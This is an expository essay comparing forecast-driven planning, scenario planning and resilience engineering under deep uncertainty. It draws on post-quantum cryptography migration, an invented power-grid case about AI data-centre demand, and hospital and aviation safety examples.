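# Scenario planning and resilience engineering for decisions about advanced technology under deep uncertainty

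## Deep uncertainty and planning from forecasts

Scenario planning and resilience engineering are two ways of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. In scenario planning, an organisation writes several contrasting accounts of how the future could go and checks its strategy against each. In resilience engineering, researchers and engineers study and design systems and organisations that keep working through trouble, including trouble nobody foresaw. Advocates offer both as alternatives or complements to the more usual practice of planning from a forecast of what will probably happen. Their argument applies most directly to new technologies, where experts dispute how the technology will behave and what it will lead to. Whether either approach gives better results than planning from a forecast is a separate, empirical question.

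The US government's decision in the 2020s about when to replace its cryptography shows the difficulty. Almost everything sent over the internet depends on public-key cryptography, a family of mathematical methods that let two strangers set up a private connection and check each other's identity. A powerful enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of matter, could break the methods in common use. No such machine is publicly known to exist. Even so, the Office of Management and Budget's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimates that moving the government's priority systems to replacement methods would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. This is a rough order-of-magnitude figure and excludes national security systems. Waiting for the machine to appear is also risky, because a spy can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it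 once somebody builds one.

For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 specialists how likely a code-breaking quantum computer is. On average, they put the chance at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The ranges are wide partly because the experts chose from broad bands of probability, the middle one running from 30% to 70%. The experts also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Ivezic (2026), a consultant who reviewed the survey in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*, reports that seven of the 26 put the ten-year chance at 5% or less, and six put it above 70%.

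### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Planners use "risk" in a strict sense, which goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, for cases where they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A roulette wheel fits this definition exactly. An insurer with records of a million similar houses comes close. It can calculate the average loss from fire and how much higher losses will be in a bad year, and use both to set its premiums.

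Under ordinary uncertainty there is less data, but the people involved still agree on what could happen and roughly how likely it is. For example, a power company estimating next winter's demand can repeat the insurer's calculation with a low and a high figure and see whether its decision changes.

The sum itself is simple. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, sets it out as a table with a row for each action, a column for each way the world might turn out, and a consequence in each cell. If state $j$ has probability $p_j$, and $u(c_{ij})$ is the value of what happens when one takes action $i$ in state $j$, then the expected utility of the action is

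$$EU(a_i)=\sum_j p_j\,u(c_{ij})$$

and the standard advice is to take the action with the highest total.

The cryptography decision gives a crude example of this. Suppose the government either pays $7.1 billion now, which prevents all the harm, or pays nothing and faces a probability $p$ that a code-breaking machine within ten years will cost the country some amount $L$. Paying is the better bet when $pL$ exceeds $7.1 billion. That requires $L$ to be above about $14.5 billion at a probability of 49%, about $25 billion at 28%, and $142 billion at 5%. Experts who agree that the loss would run to trillions can therefore disagree about the probability and still support the same budget. Ivezic takes roughly this view of the survey, in that the gap between 28% and 49% makes no practical difference to whether one should start.

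Uncertainty is deep when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot, 2016) adds disagreement about the boundaries of the system under study. Uncertainty can be deep even when every expert holds a confident probability, if the group has no accepted way to choose between them. The cryptography case has several of these features. There is no agreed way to value the harm from ten years of exposed government correspondence, agencies are still finding out which of their machines contain the old methods, and the new methods might have flaws of their own.

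A planner in this position cannot produce one expected value that all parties will accept, but can still calculate how each plan would do in each of many futures, how much worse it would do there than the best plan for that future (its regret), and at what probability the choice between plans changes, as in the break-even figures above. Helgeson also describes rules that need no probabilities, such as judging each action by its worst consequence. All of these methods require someone to list the plans and futures in a table first, and none can account for a future missing from it.

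### How forecast-driven planning works, and where it works well

Forecast-driven planning, which its critics call "predict-then-act", starts with a prediction, which is either the single most likely course of events or a set of probabilities. Planners then list what could go wrong and rank these risks by likelihood and impact, often by multiplying the two, so that money goes to the highest-ranked risks. They draw up options suited to the predicted conditions and choose the one that does best under them. Careful planners then vary a few assumptions to check whether that option still does best.

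Helgeson describes the same order of work in planning for climate change, under the name "top-down", and finds two weaknesses in it. Forecasters have to decide which quantities to get right before anyone has told them what the decision depends on, so they may spend years on detail that doesn't affect it. And if the forecast is overconfident, the planners will consider too narrow a set of options. The second weakness is worse, because a late check on the assumptions only compares options already on the list.

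Forecasts are still useful for planning when the horizon is short, the same kind of event recurs often, and mistakes show up quickly enough to correct. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about 70% of the time. Grid operators and insurers work under similar conditions. In these fields, preparing for every conceivable future would mostly waste money. Methods built for deep uncertainty take time and analysts, and they add little where people already understand the odds or have only a couple of options.

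Some experts also defend longer-range forecasts. When experts disagreed about whether to attach probabilities to climate scenarios, some said the science could not support them. Others replied that readers given no probabilities would make up their own, which would be worse.

### Why advanced technology is a hard case

With a new technology there may be no record of similar cases to learn from. Even for the Channel Tunnel, where forecasters knew a great deal about trains and about how many people crossed the sea by ferry, most of them left out competition from low-cost airlines and the ferry operators' price cuts. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, passenger numbers had still not reached the predicted level. A code-breaking quantum computer has no precedent at all, so forecasts rest on expert judgement, and nobody can yet check how accurate that judgement is. The upper ten-year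 average in Mosca and Piani's series rose from 34% to 49% in a single year, while the panel shrank from 32 experts to 26. Ivezic points out that with so few people and such broad bands, two or three of them changing their answer can produce a striking jump. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the rise reflected new information about the technology.

Ivezic's own remedy is a better forecast, based on measured engineering progress instead of opinion, and this has some merit. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking a standard 2048-bit key would take about 20 million physical qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. By May 2025 the estimate was under one million, and a later paper, on aggressive assumptions, brought it below 100,000. Forecasters can track such numbers from month to month to measure how far away a known obstacle is, but the numbers don't help them anticipate obstacles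 or shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

Some of a technology's behaviour also appears only when people use or attack it. On 5 December 2026 the leading AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had been there all along. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the flaws do not affect the new quantum-resistant standards. However, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that separate work published by Anthropic that week weakens the mathematics behind two of those standards, though it gives no practical way to break them. The standards had come through a ten-year selection process in which many of the world's leading cryptographers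 examined the candidates.

The AI models are also hard to predict. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic skill before release "to learn what they can do", which suggests that the builders could not determine it from the design alone. The Office of Management and Budget warned that a computer system that cannot adopt the new cryptography may delay others that depend on it, and said that the best way to find such dependencies is to test in real working conditions.

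Forecasts can also change what happens, because people act on them. If governments and companies believe that a code-breaking machine is coming, they replace their cryptography, and the machine does less damage when it arrives. A forecast of heavy damage may therefore score badly for accuracy because it was useful. A forecast can also hasten what it predicts. A government that hears that a rival is close to some technology may spend more on it, and so develop it sooner.

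Forecasts also become political targets, because opponents of a policy can attack the prediction behind it without discussing whether the policy is sound. This is one of Lempert's concerns in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), which argues that methods built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep. Lempert helped develop one of the main alternatives at RAND, the American policy research institute, so is not a neutral party. The criticism of forecasts may well be right, but it does not show that the alternatives do better.

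### Two other ways to prepare

Scenario planning came out of the Cold War. Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist at RAND, wrote scenarios in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might start and unfold, a subject on which there were no data. Pierre Wack took the idea into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s, shortly before the oil crisis of 1973, his team described futures in which oil-producing countries held back supply. A scenario in this sense is a coherent account of one way the future could go. Its writers use it to examine how their present plans would fare in that future, not to predict what will happen.

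Resilience engineering is younger than scenario planning and grew out of the study of accidents. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods, Nancy Leveson and other safety researchers founded the field at a meeting in Sweden in 2004 and in a 2006 book. The usual approach to safety was to find the causes of past accidents and put a barrier in the way of each. The founders thought this missed much of the day-to-day safety of complicated work, which comes from people noticing when the procedure does not fit the situation and adjusting. They wanted organisations to build that capacity deliberately. Hollnagel later divided it into the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate.

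The two approaches overlap, since anticipation is on Hollnagel's list and a scenario exercise may well end with a decision to buy spare capacity. The main difference is that scenario planning prepares an organisation for futures that somebody involved can imagine, while resilience engineering should also help with futures that nobody imagined, because spare capacity and the freedom to change course are useful whatever causes the trouble.

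American policy on cryptography contains some of each. The government built its programme around one possible future, in which quantum computers arrive. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a White House memorandum of June 2026, told agencies to convert their most sensitive systems in stages by 2030 and 2031, and the rest by 2035. Vought also told them to make their systems "cryptographically agile", so that they could swap one algorithm for another with little disruption. One way is to name the algorithm in a settings file that an administrator can edit, whereas older software has it built into the program. The stated purpose of this agility was to prepare for any future weakness in cryptography, whatever its source. Less than six months later, AI models had found weaknesses unrelated to quantum computers, and Otto reported that the National Security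 Agency was stressing that the ability to replace an algorithm matters as much as the algorithm's strength.

The lessons from this event are limited. Cryptographers have always known that somebody might find a better conventional attack, so the event was imaginable. The replacement methods chosen with quantum computers in mind also happen to address the newly found weaknesses, which favours ordinary planning. Nobody has yet compared agencies that had become agile with agencies that had not. General preparedness also costs money whether or not anyone needs it. One protection Vought discusses is running an old and a new algorithm together so that an attacker has to break both, which the memorandum calls an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

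### What "better" could mean

The claim that a planning method improves outcomes could mean that it gives people more accurate beliefs. Researchers can test this by collecting probabilities from people who used the method and people who did not, then comparing both sets with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score means a more accurate forecast.

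The claim could also be that people choose plans that hold up in more of the futures they might face, or notice sooner that a plan needs changing. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, sets this aim for Robust Decision Making, a RAND method that tests strategies against many simulated futures to improve decisions rather than predictions.

Or the claim could be about results, such as fewer accidents, higher profits, or secrets that stay secret.

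Accurate beliefs, sound decisions and good results do not guarantee one another. An agency may correctly believe that there is a 30% chance of a code-breaking machine by 2036 and do nothing. Another may spend sensibly on new cryptography and never face the attack this was meant to prevent, and anyone who looked only at results would call the money wasted. A third may ignore the threat and never be attacked. Most people ultimately care about results, but these are also the hardest to attribute to a planning method, because disasters are rare and organisations that adopt scenario planning or resilience engineering may also be richer or better run than those that do not.

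## How scenario planning works

By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 reported using scenario planning (Phadnis, 2017). Its users have never settled on one way of doing it. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The Current state of scenario development*, count more than two dozen techniques and regret that most practitioners don't know there is more than one. The technique they do know comes from Pierre Wack's work at Shell and belongs to the intuitive logics school. Its users work in groups, mostly in words, and ask what could plausibly happen and why.

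Definitions of a scenario vary less than the methods do. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) reviewed more than 400 definitions and found that they largely share the same elements, including that scenarios concern outside forces and come in sets.

### Intuitive logics, step by step

An invented example, with invented figures, illustrates the steps. Northmoor Grid owns the power lines in a region where technology firms want to build AI data centres. Its managers must decide what to build so that the network can carry demand on the coldest winter evenings ten years from now.

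The first step is to fix the decision and the time horizon. Ten years suits Northmoor because a new high-voltage line takes seven years, four to get permission and land and three to build. Participants are usually senior managers, working with an outside facilitator. The facilitator may also invite "remarkable people", the practitioners' term for outsiders with expert or unconventional views who can challenge the group.

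Everyone then lists driving forces, which are the political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal factors that matter to the decision and that the organisation mostly can't control. They do this alone and then together, often on sticky notes, and sort the notes into clusters. In *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, Wright, Bradfield and Cairns show a cluster named "level of growth in inner city housing", made up of eight notes on matters such as interest rates, zoning and developers' interest. Northmoor's managers end up with twelve clusters, including planning law, the efficiency of AI chips and the price of gas.

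Some of these forces are already largely settled. Mind Tools, a management training site, repeats scenario planner Lawrence Wilkinson's example that anyone who counts the children in California's elementary schools can predict how many students its high schools will have some years later. Northmoor knows which housing estates have permission and how fast homes are switching to electric heating. After allowing for both, it expects to have 500 megawatts (MW) to spare at the evening peak in year ten. It also knows from the developers' applications that almost all the data centres would connect in years seven to ten. These facts go into every scenario unchanged.

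The group charts the remaining clusters by importance and predictability, then picks two that matter a great deal and are hard to predict, called the critical uncertainties. Northmoor's managers choose as theirs how fast data-centre demand will grow and whether the centres can shift their load to other times. A centre that is training an AI model may be able to pause for a few hours in the evening, while one that answers users' questions mostly can't. The managers give each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes. Demand in year ten is either 1,200 MW or 4,500 MW, and the centres can cut either a third of their load at the peak or none of it.

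Crossing the two axes gives four futures, and a subgroup writes the story of each, with the main events, their order and their causes. In the fast and fixed story, AI assistants become part of ordinary office work within three years. Their makers want data centres that run all day and are close to customers. By year five, several firms are building them around Northmoor's largest city, and the government, which wants the jobs, won't let the company turn the firms away. The company does nothing in the story because, in the basic method, the stories describe the conditions the organisation will have to cope with, and its own choices come afterwards.

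Northmoor then tests its options in each future. It can upgrade existing lines and substations, which adds 700 MW for £300 million. It can build two new lines, of 1,800 MW and 1,500 MW, for £900 million each. And for £60 million it can install a control system through which it pays data centres to cut their load at the peak. (The sizes fit the gaps exactly only to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| Future | Data-centre load at the peak | Shortfall if Northmoor builds nothing | What closes the gap |
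|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and fixed | 4,500 MW | 4,000 MW | Upgrades and both lines |
| Fast and flexible | 3,000 MW | 2,500 MW | Upgrades, the larger line and the control system |
| Slow and fixed | 1,200 MW | 700 MW | Upgrades |
| Slow and flexible | 800 MW | 300 MW | Upgrades |

The upgrades help in all four futures, so Northmoor can start on them before anyone settles the arguments about AI. The larger line is useful only if demand grows fast. The smaller line helps only in the fast and fixed future, and the control system only in the fast and flexible one. When growth is slow, the upgrades can carry the full 1,200 MW even if no centre cuts back.

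A planner who took the midpoint of the demand range, 2,850 MW, would make the upgrades and commit to the larger line. That would waste £900 million if growth were slow, and would still leave the network 1,500 MW short in the fast and fixed future. Northmoor also makes the upgrades, but it spends £40 million per line on permission and land and puts off construction. The managers found this plan without agreeing on probabilities, though a decision analyst with agreed probabilities could have found it too.

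### Signposts

Delaying construction only works if somebody notices when to stop waiting. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns list eight standard stages, which end once the stories are written, so testing the options and choosing signposts are additional steps. The Asian Productivity Organization's training manual, *Strategic Foresight Scenario Planning* (2019), covers implications, options and indicators in one chapter, after the chapter on storytelling.

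With the upgrades, Northmoor's network could carry 1,200 MW of data centres. The managers agree to start the larger line once the centres connected or under construction pass that figure. They ignore applications, because a developer can cheaply apply for the same project in five regions. The larger line would raise the network's capacity to 3,000 MW. To learn how much load data centres will cut, which is the other axis, Northmoor pays one centre to cut its load on twenty winter evenings. If demand from the centres connected or under construction, minus the cuts the trial suggests, passes 3,000 MW, the company also builds the smaller line. If the centres can cut a third of their load, it installs the control system.

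A data centre and a power line each take about three years to build, so these triggers leave no time for delays. A trigger of 1,000 MW would leave some slack, but it would also start construction in a future where demand stops at 1,200 MW and the line is never needed. Every signpost involves this trade-off between late warnings and false alarms, and a vague one ("watch the AI market") only makes the trade-off harder to see.

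Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) call signposts "early warning signals" in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*. They describe case research at Nokia and the oil company Statoil in which the researchers argued that scenario work and monitoring are more effective together, because managers get a continuous service instead of an occasional exercise.

### Schools that use probabilities

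*The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts the methods into three schools: intuitive logics, the French *La Prospective*, and probabilistic modified trends. Crawford reports in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* that the schools are usually distinguished by the futures they deal with. Intuitive logics deals with plausible futures, *La Prospective* with preferred ones, and probabilistic modified trends with probable ones.

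Gaston Berger developed *La Prospective* and Michel Godet expanded it. Its users often describe one desirable future and ask how to bring it about. For Northmoor, this might be a region that attracts data centres without raising household bills. The government would have to help create that future, whereas an intuitive logics team would treat the government as an outside force. *La Prospective* also uses numerical methods. According to Wright and colleagues, its users, like those of probabilistic modified trends, look for the most probable scenarios and rely on consultants who know the modelling tools.

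Probabilistic modified trends covers two techniques. In trend-impact analysis, the analyst extends a trend from past data and adjusts it for possible events that have no precedent in the data. Suppose Northmoor's data-centre load is on trend to reach 2,500 MW in year ten, and experts see a 20% chance of a new chip that would cut it by 1,000 MW. The expected load falls by 200 MW, to 2,300 MW. A computer can do the same for a long list of events and produce a range around the trend.

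Cross-impact analysis deals with events that affect one another. Suppose politicians might ban new data centres, and experts put the chance at 35% without the new chip but only 10% with it. The chance of neither event is then 52%, of the ban alone 28%, of the chip alone 18%, and of both 2%. An analyst who treated the two events as independent would put the chance of both at 6%, three times the correct figure. These results are useful only if the experts' estimates are meaningful.

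Followers of intuitive logics doubt that they do. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, defends them with the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who argued in 1949 that people facing such decisions can't list every possible outcome. Probabilities need a complete list because they have to add up to 100%. If Northmoor gave each of its scenarios 25%, somebody might then think of a fifth future, in which the data centres build their own power stations and barely use the network. At least one of the old numbers would have to fall, even though nobody had learned anything new about those futures. Shackle proposed that people instead judge how hard each outcome is to believe. A new possibility needn't change their disbelief in the old ones.

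Critics can answer that an analyst may set aside some probability for "something else", and that anyone who spends money is making a judgement about probability anyway. Northmoor, for example, pays £40 million for permission to build the smaller line, which it needs only in the fast and fixed future. If having the permission ready would save £400 million in that future, the payment makes sense only if that future has a more than 10% chance of happening, so managers who approve it are acting as if it does.

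Scoring methods have the same problem. In one that Wright, Bradfield and Cairns describe, the group ranks every combination of strategy and scenario on each objective, then adds up the ranks for each strategy. This gives every scenario equal weight, which is also a judgement. Shackle's argument seems strong against exact probabilities but weaker against rough ones. Northmoor's managers may well agree that the chance is above 10%, which is all they need to know for this decision.

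### Changing minds, and the conjunction fallacy

Many practitioners care less about the table of options than about its effect on the people who fill it in. Wack wanted scenarios to make managers "question their own model of reality" (quoted in Crawford). Experienced managers formed their picture of how their business works over years when it did work that way, and they easily overlook evidence that doesn't fit. They can easily agree that demand is uncertain and then carry on as before. On this theory, working out how half-built data centres could end up empty should make managers less sure of the old picture and help them recognise such a future when it begins.

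The trouble is that stories persuade people for bad reasons as well as good ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, start from what may be the simplest law of probability, that two things together can't be more likely than either of them alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler one that it includes, because the added detail makes the story more coherent. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be broken off, and gave a higher figure. Each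 forecaster saw only one of the statements, so none could have taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion.

Scenario writers add this kind of detail on purpose. Suppose Northmoor's fast and fixed story has five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before. Every step sounds likely, but the whole story has only a 33% chance of coming true ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Wright and colleagues accept that writing a scenario may give people too much confidence in it, but point out that a group writes several scenarios with different chains of causes.

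After running four experiments, Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, developed this into a theory that scenario planning may work by using one bias to counter another. The conjunction fallacy makes each story too convincing, but a manager who was too sure of one future should become less sure of any single future after finding four of them convincing. Nothing guarantees that the two errors will cancel, however. A group that spent two days on one vivid story and an hour on the rest might end up worse off than before. Phadnis found only three earlier experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement. All three used students, and the two that measured confidence had conflicting results.

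### Where the practice goes wrong

Two axes give managers four stories they can remember, but leave out most combinations of outcomes. If ten of Northmoor's twelve clusters were uncertain, with two outcomes each, there would be 1,024 combinations, and the managers looked at four. None of the four includes data centres with their own power stations, which could make both new lines useless. FoAM's field guide *2x2 Uncertainty* warns that the technique tends to produce "exaggerated versions of the present".

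Wright, Bradfield and Cairns similarly complain that groups reason forward from familiar causes, so their stories are plausible but not very surprising. One remedy is to work backwards from an extreme result for something the group cares about, such as a collapse in Northmoor's income. The group asks what could cause it, then whether the result could be even worse. It would probably think of the private power stations this way.

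Groups also choose futures they are comfortable with. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, home of the agency's human spaceflight programme. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy. Planners chose a team from outside the leadership, and it wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the team's outward-looking scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre stayed as dominant as ever. In 2020 a private company, SpaceX, flew NASA astronauts to the space station.

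González and Heracleous report that the rejected idea still shaped the centre's later partnerships. They may be right, but one of the two researchers had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, and a single case can't show what the centre would have done without the exercise.

Rank makes the problem worse, since junior staff may not want to tell senior managers that their favourite future is unlikely. Some facilitators therefore appoint a devil's advocate or have subgroups attack each other's scenarios. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups that argued in these ways rated their decisions more highly than groups that sought consensus. These were the participants' own ratings, so they don't show that the decisions were better.

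Even good scenarios may never influence a decision. Chermack and colleagues also summarise a study of 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about how they had built the scenarios or used them in their strategy, and only some showed a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. Many treated the exercise as "box-ticking". In the basic version of intuitive logics, the final comparison is often just a grid of ticks and crosses, which Wright and colleagues note gives no way to trade one objective against another. For Northmoor, a tick for reliable supply and a cross for household bills would not settle which should matter more.

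### Faster and automated scenarios

A conventional exercise can take six months or more, by which time the decision may already have been made. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, reduce the work by starting from the "ghost scenario", the unstated future on which a company's present strategy is based. The team lists the assumptions behind this future, senior managers pick the few that matter most, and the team builds new scenarios to contradict them. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help with research and turn workshop notes into stories and short videos.

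The Finnish food company Fazer started with 15 assumptions, many of them about raw materials, and had about six draft scenarios within two months. In one, efforts to limit climate change fail and the crops that Fazer buys suffer badly. The British insurer Unum began in January 2025 and presented its scenarios to executives in March. It chose two assumptions, how AI would affect the demand for workers and how far the government would intervene, so the faster method still left out most uncertainties.

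Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce the stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. Nobody timed a comparable team working without AI, and two of the four authors work for these companies. Fazer asked outside experts to check the AI's output, and Unum's staff went back to the original sources, so checking may have taken up some of the time saved. Fazer also found that managers too easily put scenarios aside unless the company built them into its normal strategy reviews, a problem that faster writing doesn't solve.

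*Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared scenario planning workshops with and without an AI assistant. Thirty-two managers from three Taiwanese firms attended four-hour workshops, where ten used whiteboards and sticky notes and 22 used the assistant. The AI groups rated the process a better use of their time (4.41 against 3.40). They also listed more driving forces (25.5 on average against 14) and more strategic options (12.5 against 7), though everyone wrote three scenarios.

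The counts come from one ordinary workshop and two with AI, so the difference could easily be due to the firms. Wu reports p-values of 0.055 and 0.088, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but recalculating them from the averages and spreads in the same table gives about 0.23 and 0.28. A longer list of driving forces also isn't necessarily better, especially when the group will keep only two. Other research on AI in scenario planning is under way, but Chermack and colleagues mention that several papers on it submitted to the journal issue they edited did not pass review.

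*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) describes a program that generates scenarios without language models and is meant to address the problem of considering too few futures. The analyst describes the actors, what each one wants, and the events that can happen, including what must be true before each event and what changes after it. The analyst also names the drivers, which are the facts whose final values distinguish one scenario from another. The program searches the possible chains of events up to a set length and returns one story for each combination of final values it can reach. Fixed rules exclude stories in which somebody acts for no reason or everything ends as expected. Because the search takes seconds, an analyst can repeat it whenever the news changes.

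Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021, allowing chains of five events. Of the 15 possible pairs, five went to war in at least one of the program's stories. Three of those five exchanged attacks within the next five years (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs did. But the news data the program started from had already marked seven pairs as hostile or tense, including these three, so it only narrowed seven candidates to five. The researchers also knew how those years had turned out, although they used data from 2020 to set the thresholds for reading the news. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a test.

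The stories can be strange. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support and then threatens Russia. In the real war, Iran supplied Russia with drones. An analyst who took signposts from that story would have watched for the wrong events.

On shipping routes, the program found the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. It missed the stoppages at European car and tyre factories a month later, which it could have reached only through a chain of more than five events. For the Panama Canal, it correctly included a future in which ships divert, and it routed them around the tip of South America. When drought cut traffic through the canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by train. The program could not have produced this option because its model did not include a railway.

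## How resilience engineering works

Scenarios don't help people prepare for a future that nobody wrote down, such as the switch to rail that the Panama Canal model could not produce. Resilience engineers study what people do when events no longer fit the plan. They came to this question by studying accidents.

### Accidents without a broken part

The usual search for the causes of past accidents relies on hindsight. In *Resilience Engineering Concepts*, the prologue to the field's founding book, Woods and Hollnagel complain that hindsight has often dominated safety research and practice.

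Looking back at an accident for its cause helps little when nothing failed. Suppose a hypothetical hospital is crowded one winter evening. The intensive care unit must keep one nurse for each patient, so it asks the emergency department to finish all blood tests before sending anyone up. Two very sick patients therefore spend an extra two hours there. To free nurses for them, the emergency department moves a man with stomach pain from a bed to a chair in the corridor. The laboratory has a backlog, so it starts running tests in batches. The man's result, which points to a severe infection, arrives ninety minutes late. No nurse is close enough to notice how ill he looks, and he dies the next day.

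Staff had made each of these adjustments many times before, and each was a reasonable way to cope with a busy evening, but the combination caused harm. An investigator could still blame someone, perhaps the nurse who chose the chair, and ban chairs in corridors, but then the department would have nowhere to put less urgent patients on the next crowded evening.

Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, make a similar argument about aviation. A part can be reliable, meaning it does its job at the specified rate, but its safety depends on the parts and people around it. They accept that the older approach still works in moderately safe activities such as driving, charter flights and the chemical industry, where near misses involve the same factors as accidents, but they think airlines have already gained most of its benefits.

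They may overstate this. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019 each began with false readings from a single sensor, a fault close to a broken part. But Dekker and colleagues cite the same crashes as a case where economic pressure limited how much pilots practised handling surprises after a design change, and both explanations can be true.

A system can avoid the worst outcome even when its parts fail. In July 1989 an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke up and cut all three hydraulic lines, which left the pilots without their normal controls. They worked out how to steer by adjusting the thrust of the other two engines, and 185 people survived the crash landing.

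### Work as imagined and work as done

Most people who follow procedures for a living know that the procedures don't quite describe the job. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, Hollnagel uses "work as imagined" for the job as designers and managers picture it, and "work as done" for what pilots, technicians and others actually do.

Eastholme's procedure requires two nurses to check every dose of medicine. At night, two nurses care for 24 patients. If both went to every bed, some patients would wait hours for painkillers, so the nurses check only the most dangerous drugs together and sign the form for the rest. The managers see complete forms and believe the procedure works.

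If the managers found out, they could order the nurses to follow the rule. Woods (2018) warns in *Resilience is a Verb* that such pressure leads people to hide their adjustments and discourages the initiative they need when an event fits no rule. An article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary adds that people who assume a procedure is correct usually notice only where the work falls short of it. Eastholme's managers would see a missed check, but not that the procedure needs more nurses than they have provided.

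The nurses' adjustment may still be a bad one. The joint check exists because people sometimes pick up the wrong drug, and a few months without an accident don't prove that it is unnecessary. Woods accepts that people with too much initiative can end up working against one another. A gap between the procedure and the work is a reason to investigate, and either may need to change.

### Safety-I and Safety-II

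Hollnagel turned these observations into two definitions of safety. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) defines Safety-I as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong, and Safety-II as a system's ability to succeed under varying conditions. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, an organisation that studies only failures ignores the other 9,999. If that organisation became perfectly safe, it would have no failures to count and would struggle to show that its spending on safety had achieved anything.

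They also reject the assumption that success comes from people following the plan and failure from something malfunctioning. They think people succeed by adjusting to conditions, and that the same adjustments occasionally end badly. The corridor chair at Eastholme, for example, was useful on most evenings.

A Safety-II investigator would therefore ask how the chair usually worked. Suppose she watches thirty crowded evenings and finds that on nearly all of them a senior nurse checked each patient in the corridor every half hour. These rounds aren't in any procedure. On the evening the man fell ill, the nurse was taking another patient to intensive care. Eastholme can now assign the rounds to a named person and keep the chairs. A good conventional investigator might have found this too, but would have had less reason to watch evenings when nothing went wrong.

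The example also shows why one approach can't replace the other, since the investigator learned that the round mattered by comparing ordinary evenings with the one that ended in a death. In *Resilience Engineering*, a review of their field's first twenty years, Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) report the criticism that nobody can study what goes well without understanding what goes wrong. Hollnagel and colleagues themselves want organisations to combine the two approaches and keep many of their existing methods.

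### The four potentials

Hollnagel's four potentials are the abilities that, in his view, an organisation needs for this kind of performance. The definitions here follow Hollnagel (2010).

Responding means dealing with regular and irregular conditions effectively and flexibly. When eight patients are waiting for a ward bed, Eastholme's night manager can open six extra beds within an hour, provided there are nurses to staff them. If the plan counts on nurses who are already busy elsewhere, the hospital is much less able to respond than its managers think.

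Monitoring means following short-term developments and threats and updating the assessment of risks. Deaths are a late signal, so Eastholme counts patients waiting for beds and nurses who could take on another patient. It also needs to check that these numbers still measure what they used to. If the emergency department starts moving patients to a corridor where they aren't counted, the figures will improve while the danger grows.

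Learning means understanding correctly what happened and why. Eastholme learned about the corridor round from evenings that nobody would have reported as incidents. It would have learned little if it had filed the finding and done nothing to make sure the round happened.

Anticipating means looking for threats and opportunities further ahead. A neighbouring hospital may close its emergency department in two years, which would send Eastholme perhaps twenty more patients a day. Scenario planning helps with anticipating such changes, and the signposts chosen as part of it can then be monitored.

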